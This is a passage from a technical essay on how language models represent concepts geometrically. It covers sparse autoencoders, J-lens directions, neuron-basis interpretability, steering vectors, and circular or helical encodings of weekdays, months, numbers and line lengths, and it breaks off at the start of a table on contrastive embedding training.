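where each v is the direction of one concept and each a is its intensity, which is zero for most concepts in any given text.

Several common tools depend on this picture. A linear probe takes the dot product of the activation with one direction and treats the result as the amount of the concept. Steering with a vector v usually means adding αv to the activation, on the assumption that a larger α gives more of the same concept. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find all the directions at once.

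### Why researchers left neurons behind

Neurons are the more obvious place to look for concepts. The feedforward network in each layer computes an intermediate list of numbers, and each entry is a neuron. A neuron with activation *a* adds *a·w* to the residual stream, where *w* is the neuron's fixed output vector.

A network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we instead rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) again. The result depends on the choice of axes, so the neurons' axes have a special role in the network's computation.

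The residual stream has no such operation, so in theory its coordinates should matter no more than random directions, but in practice they stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes this to Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales its steps separately for each dimension. If that is right, the loss does not cause this part of the geometry.

Researchers moved away from neurons because many of them respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for such polysemantic neurons was superposition, the overlap of directions in a network with more concepts than dimensions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts. Their directions can be 120 degrees apart:

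A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, the activation has a dot product of 1 with A and −0.5 with B and C. A ReLU in the next layer removes the negative values, leaving only A. If A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and its dot product with each is only 0.5. If all three are present, the vectors cancel. So this arrangement works only if the concepts rarely occur together, although Prieto and colleagues showed that overlap between related concepts can help. The first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, so it looks like an arbitrary mixture.

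*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. If two neurons represent two concepts with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both concepts. But there is no superposition, because the directions are at right angles and two dimensions are enough for two concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the problem, researchers need a way to recover the overlapping directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another network's activations. It approximates each activation x as

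x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i, where f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i·x + c_i)

Here d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i(x) is its strength. The vectors e_i and d_i and the constants b and c_i are adjustable. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at a time. The largest version had 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active per token on average. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text.

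The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest version, about 65% of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one layer with reconstructions from the best autoencoders of the time usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

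The penalty can also affect which directions the autoencoder finds. Suppose two concepts always occur together and have unit vectors at right angles. Representing them as two features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single feature along their sum gives only 1.41. The autoencoder would then find one direction even if the model used the two concepts separately. How close an autoencoder's features are to each other therefore depends partly on its own loss.

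### Directions that a model can put into words

Another way to find directions is to start from their effect on the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They calculated how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ would change the final-layer activations at the same position and all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix J for each layer. With u_t for the unembedding of token t, the vector for that token at layer ℓ is

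v_t = Jᵀ u_t

Adding v_t to an activation makes the model more likely, on average, to output token t now or later. The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Because the Jacobian J can stretch some directions and shrink others, the cosine between two tokens' vectors can be different in a middle layer than in the unembedding table.

Backpropagation uses the same derivatives, one text at a time, so a training step pushes a middle-layer activation roughly along vectors of this kind, much as it pushes a context vector along unembeddings.

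At any moment, only about 25 of these vectors are meaningfully active. The researchers use "J-space" to mean the set of activations that such small combinations can form. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10% of the variance, but it has a large effect on what the model can report. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, it answered "Soccer". After they swapped the activation's components along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors, it answered "Rugby".

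They split the model's vector for each concept into its J-space part and the rest, and scaled both parts to the same size, to test whether any other representation of the concept would work as well. The table gives the share of trials in which a swap moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers.

| Vectors used for the swap | Success |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
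| The rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance. The comparison somewhat favours this part, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on output words. But the lens also picked up intermediate results that the model wasn't about to output. While the model copied a sentence about a painting and, as instructed, worked out 3² − 2 without writing it down, the lens picked up "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

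This is a problem for measuring closeness by cosine. Suppose the J-space part has 6.5% of each vector's squared length. If two concepts match in that part and are at right angles in the rest, their cosine is 0.065. If they match in the rest and are at right angles in the J-space part, it is 0.935. In both cases, the cosine between the full vectors is misleading about whether the model would report similar things.

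Meaning outside the J-space still affects a model's output. When the model had to predict the next word of a story set in the past, it produced a suitable verb form, but "past" did not appear in the lens. The word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a model with its J-space suppressed can still produce fluent text and parse what it reads, but it does poorly at more complex reasoning.

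The name "workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience about information that many brain processes can share. In the model, this pattern appears only in a middle band of layers. The lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and they turn into predictions of the next token in the last few. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so concepts that take several tokens to name need an extension of the method.

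### The return to neurons

Late in 2026, several studies argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project from Anthropic's Fellows Program, used the J-lens to examine what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both in a text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in an unrelated text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream.

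In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which suggests that the layers share an approximately fixed set of coordinates. Comparing vectors from different layers is therefore more reasonable. However, Gurnee and colleagues found that applying the unembeddings directly to earlier layers gives poor readings, so the agreement is only approximate.

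Facts were spread over many neurons, so making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so information can be distributed and still be readable neuron by neuron. The 1% figure depends on the lens, though. A neuron may look cleaner than it is if it also adds something that the lens can't express as a word.

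In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers used individual neurons to steer models and detect harmful text. Steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a broader case in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition, including an example that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019. In that example, a car feature in an image model appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons.

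In Cammarata's account, most neurons that seem to detect several different things came to do so gradually, with each new thing related to an earlier one. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Image networks trained at sizes that differed by a factor of 300 also behaved differently from what superposition predicts. In smaller networks, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger networks developed separate neurons for particular kinds. If this is typical, two concepts that share a neuron tend to be related in meaning, whereas sharing a neuron would tell us little about their relationship if networks packed concepts arbitrarily.

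Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Each neuron in such a model has two poles because its activation can be positive, which adds its output vector, or negative, which subtracts it. Cammarata treats these figures as a rough guide, since they depend on how many weak activations an auditor includes and what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

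Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small feedforward networks called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which made the task easier. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

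inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest has 62 layers, so that is about 4,600 neurons per layer, compared with fewer than 300 active features in Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders. The comparison is rough, since the models differ and the autoencoders lost a good deal of information. Still, a model made of readable neurons can be too large to read.

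The reply also argues that expert neurons look selective partly because the model sorts the tokens before they reach those neurons. In two models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

### One direction, four tasks

Hewitt's experiments challenge both of Olah's rules. In one experiment, gradient descent found a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, and the vector's length alone determined which one. In the other, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

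An example with three neurons in a later layer shows how this can happen. Suppose that v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), that x and y are the coordinates of the vector a researcher adds, and that each neuron promotes one task.

| Neuron | Adding v₁ | Adding v₂ | Adding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1: ReLU(x − y) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Task 2: ReLU(y − x) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Task 3: ReLU(x + y − 1.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

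Thresholds like the 1.5 can also separate long vectors from short ones along the same direction.

The four versions of Hewitt's single vector differ only in length, so they have a cosine of 1 with each other, yet they have different effects. Adding them to the same activation produces results that are less similar than the vectors themselves. For example, if the original activation is (1, 0), adding (0, 1) gives (1, 1) and adding (0, 5) gives (1, 5), which have a cosine of 0.83. So even if a concept has a direction, comparing steering vectors by cosine ignores their length, which can determine what they do.

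The results refute the idea that any direction that steers a model must represent one concept, with the vector's length giving the concept's intensity. They don't show that models use directions this way when they read ordinary text, because the optimiser searched specifically for vectors with these effects. Hewitt anticipates the objection that such vectors are unnatural, and replies that averages of activations and directions from sparse autoencoders are odd too, and steer less well. Excluding the counterexamples would require a precise definition of "natural".

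I think the objection still has some force, because a theory of how models represent text doesn't have to cover activations that text never produces. But Hewitt's warning applies directly to anyone who steers a model, because steering creates unusual activations. The experiments also don't rule out the weaker hypothesis that some concepts have directions that behave linearly in some contexts. Hewitt accepts that linear probes and additive steering often work well.

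### Concepts as positions on a curve

Some concepts have values that don't fit on one line. Engels and colleagues, who found the circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, call a feature with several dimensions reducible, meaning it is only a bundle of simpler features, if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude are independent, while separate directions for each breed of dog never occur together.

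A circle of weekdays can't be split in either way. If Monday is at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday share a first coordinate, so the second is needed to distinguish them. The circle still lies in a flat plane, where a linear probe can read it, so Engels and colleagues reject only the part of the linear hypothesis that gives each feature a single dimension.

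Grouping sparse autoencoder directions with high cosine similarity revealed the circles. If an autoencoder had only two directions to cover the plane, it would need both to represent most days of the week. The sparsity penalty therefore favours many directions around the circle, so that one is enough for each day. As a result, several features that look like similar but separate concepts can be parts of a single curve.

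To see whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and the equivalent for months.

| Model | Weekdays correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so a clear shape in the activations doesn't guarantee the corresponding ability.

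In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues then edited the activation for the day or month named in the prompt. They fitted a circle within the five directions of greatest variance, moved the activation to the position of another day or month, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month. For weekdays in layer 8 of Mistral, the edit raised the new answer's logit to an average of 2.58 above the original answer's, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 in favor of the new answer.

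Fitting a circle to seven labelled days in five dimensions leaves a lot of freedom, so a better test used the plane that the autoencoder had found. That plane still gave a gap of 2.01. It also worked better in other layers than the fitted plane. In layer 6 it gave a gap of 2.32, while the plane fitted in layer 8 had almost no effect.

They also moved activations to points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggest that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day. That conflicts with Olah's rule about addition. The vectors for Monday and Wednesday add up to a vector at Tuesday's angle, so adding both should make the model treat the day as Tuesday. Positions between the days can have meaning too, since in a late layer, phrases such as "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday on the circle, and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

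The edits show that the circle carries enough information for this task when the rest of the activation is set to its average, but a model might also do the task in other ways. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable features of this kind, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

### Distance along a curve

If concepts lie on curves, the straight-line distance between two of them may be the wrong measure. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) argue in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that cosine similarity may encode how related two values of a concept are through the shortest path along the curve. They tested the theory's assumptions and predictions on text embeddings and language model activations.

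The months are a convenient example. Suppose they lie on a circle that accounts for three quarters of each vector's squared length, plus a second wave that goes round twice a year and accounts for the rest. The cosine between two months at an angle θ on the calendar is then

0.75 cos θ + 0.25 cos 2θ

For vectors of length one, the straight-line distance between neighbouring months is 0.67. Adding up such steps gives an approximate distance along the curve.

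| Months apart | Cosine | Sum of one-month steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.34 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 2.69 |
| 6 | −0.50 | 4.03 |

January's representation has the same cosine similarity to May's as to July's. Following the curve from month to month gives the right order and uses only the cosines between neighbouring months.

The next-token loss doesn't determine this distance either. Models with identical predictions can have final-layer representations that differ by an invertible matrix, which may turn a circle into an ellipse. Some months then lie further from their neighbours than others. But an invertible matrix can't change the order of the months around the ring, apart from reversing its direction. Prediction is therefore more likely to require this order than a particular cosine.

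### What closeness means for each carrier

Suppose one neuron fires for dogs and another for wolves. In the feedforward network's hidden layer, the two concepts correspond to the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. The output weights can bring the concepts closer together. If the neurons' output vectors are (3, 1) and (3, −1), the vectors they add to the residual stream have a cosine of 0.8.

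Training acts on the output vectors directly. If a_n(x) is the activation of neuron n in text x, and g(x) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the residual stream where the neuron writes, the derivative for its output vector is

∂L/∂w_n = Σ_x a_n(x) g(x)

The training loss has no term that compares two neurons. But two neurons receive similar updates if they fire in the same texts, or in different texts where the model's prediction needs the same correction, such as two kinds of text that both continue with "John". Their output vectors can then move together for the same reason that the unembeddings of "Monday" and "Tuesday" do.

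When directions represent concepts, we have to distinguish closeness between concepts from closeness between texts. Suppose one activation is the sum of vectors for "shop", "closed" and "Monday", and another has "Tuesday" in place of "Monday". If all four vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity is 0.67 between the activations and 0 between the two days. If the days lie on the weekday circle instead, with a cosine similarity of 0.62, the similarity between the activations rises to 0.87.

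This complicates the experiment suggested by Sober's sieve, in which training can't move related concepts close together. Keeping the directions for the seven days at right angles to one another would rule out the circle, since seven such directions need seven dimensions and the circle lies in two. But texts about Monday and Tuesday could still have similar activations, and a single neuron could still respond to both days.

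## Whether the model uses its geometry

Activations for Monday and Tuesday can be similar without the similarity affecting the model's output. In the extreme case, Theiss and colleagues' neurons have an output weight of zero, so no later computation uses them. A ring of months in a language model could be a milder case, used at one layer but not at later ones. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless another layer cancels it, so a ring used at layer 10 may still be visible at layer 20.

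To find out whether a shape matters, researchers have to change it and observe the output, but not every change tests the shape. Suppose a model stores the months as twelve points on a circle, and its later layers treat them as a lookup table with a separate rule for each point. Swapping March's point for April's would change the answer, but it would also do so if the twelve points were scattered over the plane. The swap shows that the model uses those activations, but not that it needs a circle. A model that adds months by rotating a point around the circle does need one, because "four months later" is the same rotation for every starting month. A good test therefore looks for a result that a lookup table wouldn't give. It also needs a control, such as an equally large shift in a random direction or a curve drawn through the months in the wrong order.

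### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded activations at layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer to get one point per day, then fitted a smooth curve through the points. They did the same for the outputs, using the square roots of the probabilities of each of the seven days and of all other tokens combined. The straight-line distance between these square roots is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The outputs formed a ring too, because when the answer is Friday, most of the remaining probability goes to nearby days such as Thursday and Saturday.

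They then compared distances between activations with distances along the output curve, for weekdays and three similar tasks.

| Task | Correlation using distance along the activation curve | Correlation using straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The high correlations are less impressive than they look, because the researchers supplied the order of the concepts when they fitted the curves. Suppose four concepts lie in the same order on two curves, with gaps of 1, 2 and 1 on one curve and 2, 1 and 2 on the other. The gaps are wide on one curve where they are narrow on the other, but the six pairwise distances have a correlation of 0.81, because distances along a curve add up. The effect is stronger with dozens of ages.

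The researchers tested for a causal role by steering the model. To move the answer from Monday to Thursday, for instance, they replaced the activation with each of 50 points in turn, taken either along the curve or along the straight line between the two averages. Along the curve, the probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday, while along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes got more probability than any single day. For weekdays, the total distance from the output curve was 0.34 when they steered along the activation curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Over the four tasks, this distance was about 2.8 times as large for the straight path.

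They also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and had an optimiser search for activations that would produce those outputs. For weekdays, the activations it found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

Does this show that the model computes with the ring, or only that unusual activations give unusual outputs? A made-up model without any ring helps to answer this. Suppose the activations for the seven days are all at right angles, so that no two days are closer than any others. At each day's own activation, that day has a logit of 10 and the others have 0. These are the probabilities halfway from Monday to Thursday:

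| Path | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 49% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 49% |
| Through Tuesday and Wednesday | 0.3% | 49% | 49% | 0.3% |

As in Llama, the probability jumps between days along the straight path and moves through them in order along the second path, but the second path is orderly only because we drew it through Tuesday and Wednesday. If we had drawn it through Sunday and Friday, the probability would have moved through those days just as smoothly. So the steering result mostly shows that activations close to natural ones give natural outputs. Steering along a curve fitted to the days in a shuffled order would show how much the calendar order adds.

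The reverse test is better evidence, because the optimiser didn't have the activation curve to follow. But the optimiser searched only directions in which natural activations vary a lot, and an activation that produces "Tuesday" is likely to be near the average activation for Tuesday anyway.

In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model the words along a random walk across it. They then fitted a surface to the activations. Steering along one of the surface's coordinates moved the predicted position up or down the grid and left the column almost unchanged. The model could not have learned this grid in training, so a usable geometry can form within a single prompt.

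All these interventions act on the answer, which is nearly ready for output at layer 28. Wurgaft and colleagues leave manipulating intermediate steps to future work.

### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* examines those intermediate steps in the same model. There are at least two ways to find the month six months after August. On a circle with 30 degrees per month, August is at 240 degrees, and adding 180 brings us to 60, which is February. We can also add 8 and 6 to get 14, a number the first method never produces, and then convert 14 to February.

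To look for the 14, the researchers copied part of the activation from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60% of cases the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, and it never gave a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March but produced different numbers when copied, so the model had not yet converted them to a month. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a month question, made the model answer "February".

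The model does the addition at layer 18, but the researchers couldn't reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25. Layer 18 does have circles, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and the model uses the same ones for ordinary sums. Most of the addition is done by 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total. Without them, accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%. With only them left in that layer, it was 86%. The circles may not be the whole mechanism, since the researchers could steer the answers only by making their pushes ten times the natural size.

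So the ring of months represents the month in the question and later the answer, while the model uses other circles for the arithmetic. This is compatible with the experiments in which Engels and colleagues changed a model's answers by moving the named month around its ring, because changing the month changes the number the model adds.

### Numbers on a helix

The circles for ordinary numbers are a better candidate for a geometry that a model computes with. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe the activation for a number a with nine quantities:

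a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The name "helix" comes from the shape that one straight coordinate and one circle would trace together, though the full structure has more than one circle. The circle with T = 10 works like a clock face for the last digit. On it, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180 degrees. These angles add up to 432 degrees, which is 72 degrees after subtracting a full turn. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 7 + 5 = 12. The circle with T = 2 tracks whether a number is even or odd.

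The test of whether GPT-J uses the helix was to run the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replace that number's activation with a version of the right number's activation. The table shows how much this raised the correct answer's logit at the layer where the effect was largest.

| Replacement | Rise in the correct answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The complete activation | 8.34 |
| The fitted helix | 7.21 |
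| The nine directions with the most variance | 6.13 |
| A fitted polynomial | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, which shows that the arrangement of the numbers matters. The weekday experiments lacked this kind of control.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices of the two numbers to the last position. The feedforward networks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum from them, and those in later layers turn it into an answer. They couldn't isolate how the sum's helix is built, but suspect that the model uses identities such as

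cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

This requires multiplication, and each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B multiplies two readings of the activation. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild*, in about 17 of the 28 addition neurons, one reading depends on the starting month, day or hour and the other depends on the interval. For ordinary sums, both readings depend on both numbers, so the match with the formula is less clear.

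The helix also doesn't capture everything a model represents about numbers. For multiplication by 1.5 and division without remainders, it worked less well than the nine directions with the most variance.

### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a model using a curve. Some documents limit lines to a fixed number of characters, and a model has to predict where each line breaks. If the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42, the word "aluminum" and the full stop after it need 9 more, so the line should break before the word. The model has to work out the character count itself because the tokens it receives don't include it.

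In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve in about six dimensions. Removing those dimensions greatly increased the loss at line breaks but not elsewhere. Replacing the average for 42 characters with the average for another count changed the model's prediction of a line break.

The model must then compare the count with the line width using attention, which scores a match by a dot product. A curve is better for this than a single coordinate. For example, suppose each character moves the count 2 degrees around a circle, and the attention weights rotate the count forward by 10 degrees, or five characters, before comparing it with the width.

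| Count | Line width | Characters left | Count × width | Cosine after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 2,250 | 1 |
| 95 | 100 | 5 | 9,500 | 1 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 0 |

If the character count and line width are each stored as a single coordinate, the attention score is a product that grows with both numbers, whether or not the line is nearly full, but if they are stored as angles, the score is highest when five characters are left, whatever the width. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that work this way. The cosine between a count and a matching width was at most about 0.25 in the residual stream, but close to 1 after one head's weights had transformed both. Several heads with different offsets together gave a precise estimate of the space left.

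The model clearly uses closeness here, since the cosine between a count and a width indicates whether the line is nearly full. Closeness between neighbouring counts also helps, because the model's estimates are off by about five characters. If all 150 counts were at right angles, mistaking 42 for 43 would change the activation as much as mistaking 42 for 142. Other similarities on the curve have no such use. Because the curve is squeezed into a few dimensions, the cosine between counts falls below zero as they get further apart and then rises again, and attention has to suppress the false matches this creates.

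Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict the model's mistakes on edited text. The heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker used in records of code changes. Inserting it into the aluminium prompt without changing the line's length drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. Because this experiment changed only the text, it avoids the worry that researchers created activations no text would produce.

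### When the clearest shape is not where the work happens

The computation may not happen where the geometry is clearest. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, March 2026) found that in six models, the activations for one-digit and two-digit numbers, such as 9 and 10, were further apart than the sizes of the numbers would predict. It found no such gap at 15 or between cold and hot temperatures, so the gap seems to come from how numbers are written.

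Cacioli then pushed the activations of Llama 3 8B along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers while the model judged which of two numbers was larger. The model's accuracy was at least 99.9%, so Cacioli instead measured the change in its confidence, defined as the gap between the logits of the two options.

| Layer | Change from a push along the digit direction | Change from a random push of the same size |
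|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The geometry was clearest near layer 23, but the push had about ten times as much effect at layer 5. It also raised confidence at layer 5 and lowered it at layer 8, so the same direction can have opposite effects at different layers.

The comparison between layers is rough because activations tend to get longer in later layers. The size of the push depended on each layer's probe, so the late pushes may have been small relative to the activations. Even so, the late pushes had at least ten times the effect of random ones. The causal test covers only one model, but it agrees with the month experiments, in which the ring for the answer was visible only after the model had done the addition.

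### When closeness causes errors

If models use directions to keep concepts apart, closeness can also do harm. Suppose an activation contains two concepts, with directions of length one and a cosine of c, plus some random noise. A later layer can recover the strength of each concept exactly if there is no noise. With noise, the best linear estimate has an error proportional to

1 / √(1 − c²)

This is 1 when the directions are at right angles, 1.15 when the cosine is 0.5 and 2.29 when it is 0.9.

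*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to predict which questions a model would get wrong, without asking it those questions first. One test used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. The researchers took the activations for each step separately ("author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell"), subtracted the average for similar prompts, and measured the cosine between the two results. The interference score for two directions is half the absolute value of their cosine. They kept only questions for which the model answered each step correctly on its own.

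Llama 3.2 3B made more mistakes when the score was higher. Grouping the questions by score gave a correlation of −0.855 between score and accuracy, though grouping makes a correlation look stronger than it is for single questions. OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B showed similar patterns. The overlap between the English version of a fact and directions typical of another language also predicted whether a model would fail to recall the fact in that language. The one exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, possibly because that model can look up facts directly in Chinese.

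This is a correlation, because Lu and colleagues didn't change any angles. Questions whose two steps have similar activations might be harder for some other reason. In small transformers trained on artificial commands such as "jump twice", they did rule out two other explanations, the length of the commands and how often words occurred together.

The result seems to conflict with that of Prieto and colleagues, whose network benefited from overlap between words that occur together, but that network only had to reconstruct which words were present. A model answering a two-step question has to keep the steps apart. Next-token training could therefore favour closeness for some pairs of concepts and separation for others. In the line-break task, Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the space left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, which makes it easy to tell whether the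 word fits.

### "Used now" and "learned because it is useful"

These experiments can show that a trained model uses a geometry, but not why training produced it. The ring of months also appears in word-embedding models, which never answer questions about dates, so calendar arithmetic can't explain it there. The number waves that Fu and colleagues found don't depend on co-occurrence, so a language model could get them from the frequencies of numbers and only later learn to add with them. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that pretraining is crucial for the mechanism. That is consistent with this order but doesn't establish it, since ordinary text also contains sums.

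Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that models use the helix because adding with it is more accurate than adding along a line. In preliminary tests, GPT-J would have been much less accurate if it had relied on the straight coordinate alone, because that coordinate is noisy. Training might therefore keep the helix even if it first arose by accident.

The curve that represents the character count is the strongest candidate for a geometry that a model learned because it was useful. Several attention heads in the first two layers have to work together to build it, and it is hard to see why training would produce this arrangement if the curve didn't improve predictions. But Gould and Lewontin criticised this kind of inference from good design, so it needs a test.

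Researchers could test why the curve forms by training two models on the same documents, one with the original line breaks and one with the lines joined. If the curve formed only in the first model, its usefulness for predicting line breaks would be a good explanation. They could also prevent the curve from forming and see whether the loss at line breaks stays higher. As a control, they could restrict an unrelated set of directions to the same degree.

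Saved copies of a model from different stages of training would also help, because they could show whether the geometry forms before any later layer uses it. If it does, that use can't be why it formed, although it could explain why the geometry lasts or grows stronger.

Researchers would also have to repeat these tests over several training runs. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) showed that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights can change the algorithm it learns from the same training data. A geometry that one model needs for its algorithm may be useless to another that makes the same predictions.

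## What happens when closeness is written into the loss

The next-token loss never compares the vectors of two texts, but developers of search tools often train language models further with a loss that does. Closeness is an explicit training target in the resulting models. A newer method adds a whole shape, such as a helix of numbers, to the loss during ordinary pretraining. Researchers can then test whether a model learns a skill sooner if training supplies the geometry that the skill uses.

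### Pulling texts together and pushing them apart

A sentence-embedding model turns a text into a single vector, so that a program can find the documents closest to a query. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, describe the usual way to make one from a language model, which is to remove the unembeddings, combine the final-layer activations for a text into one vector, and train the model on pairs of texts with similar meanings.

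The standard loss for this training is InfoNCE, a contrastive loss. For a text a and its partner p,

L = −log [exp(cos(a, p)/τ) / Σ_c exp(cos(a, c)/τ)]

The sum runs over the partner and a set of other texts, the negatives. The constant τ, the temperature, controls how much small differences in cosine matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, show that the next-token loss has the same form, with a context vector in place of *a*, unembeddings in place of the candidate texts, and dot products in place of cosines. Both losses therefore pull a pair together and push the other candidates away, but the next-token loss pairs a context with a token, while the contrastive loss pairs two texts.

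Suppose the query is "How do I reset my password?" and there are three candidates.

| Candidate | Cosine with the query | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
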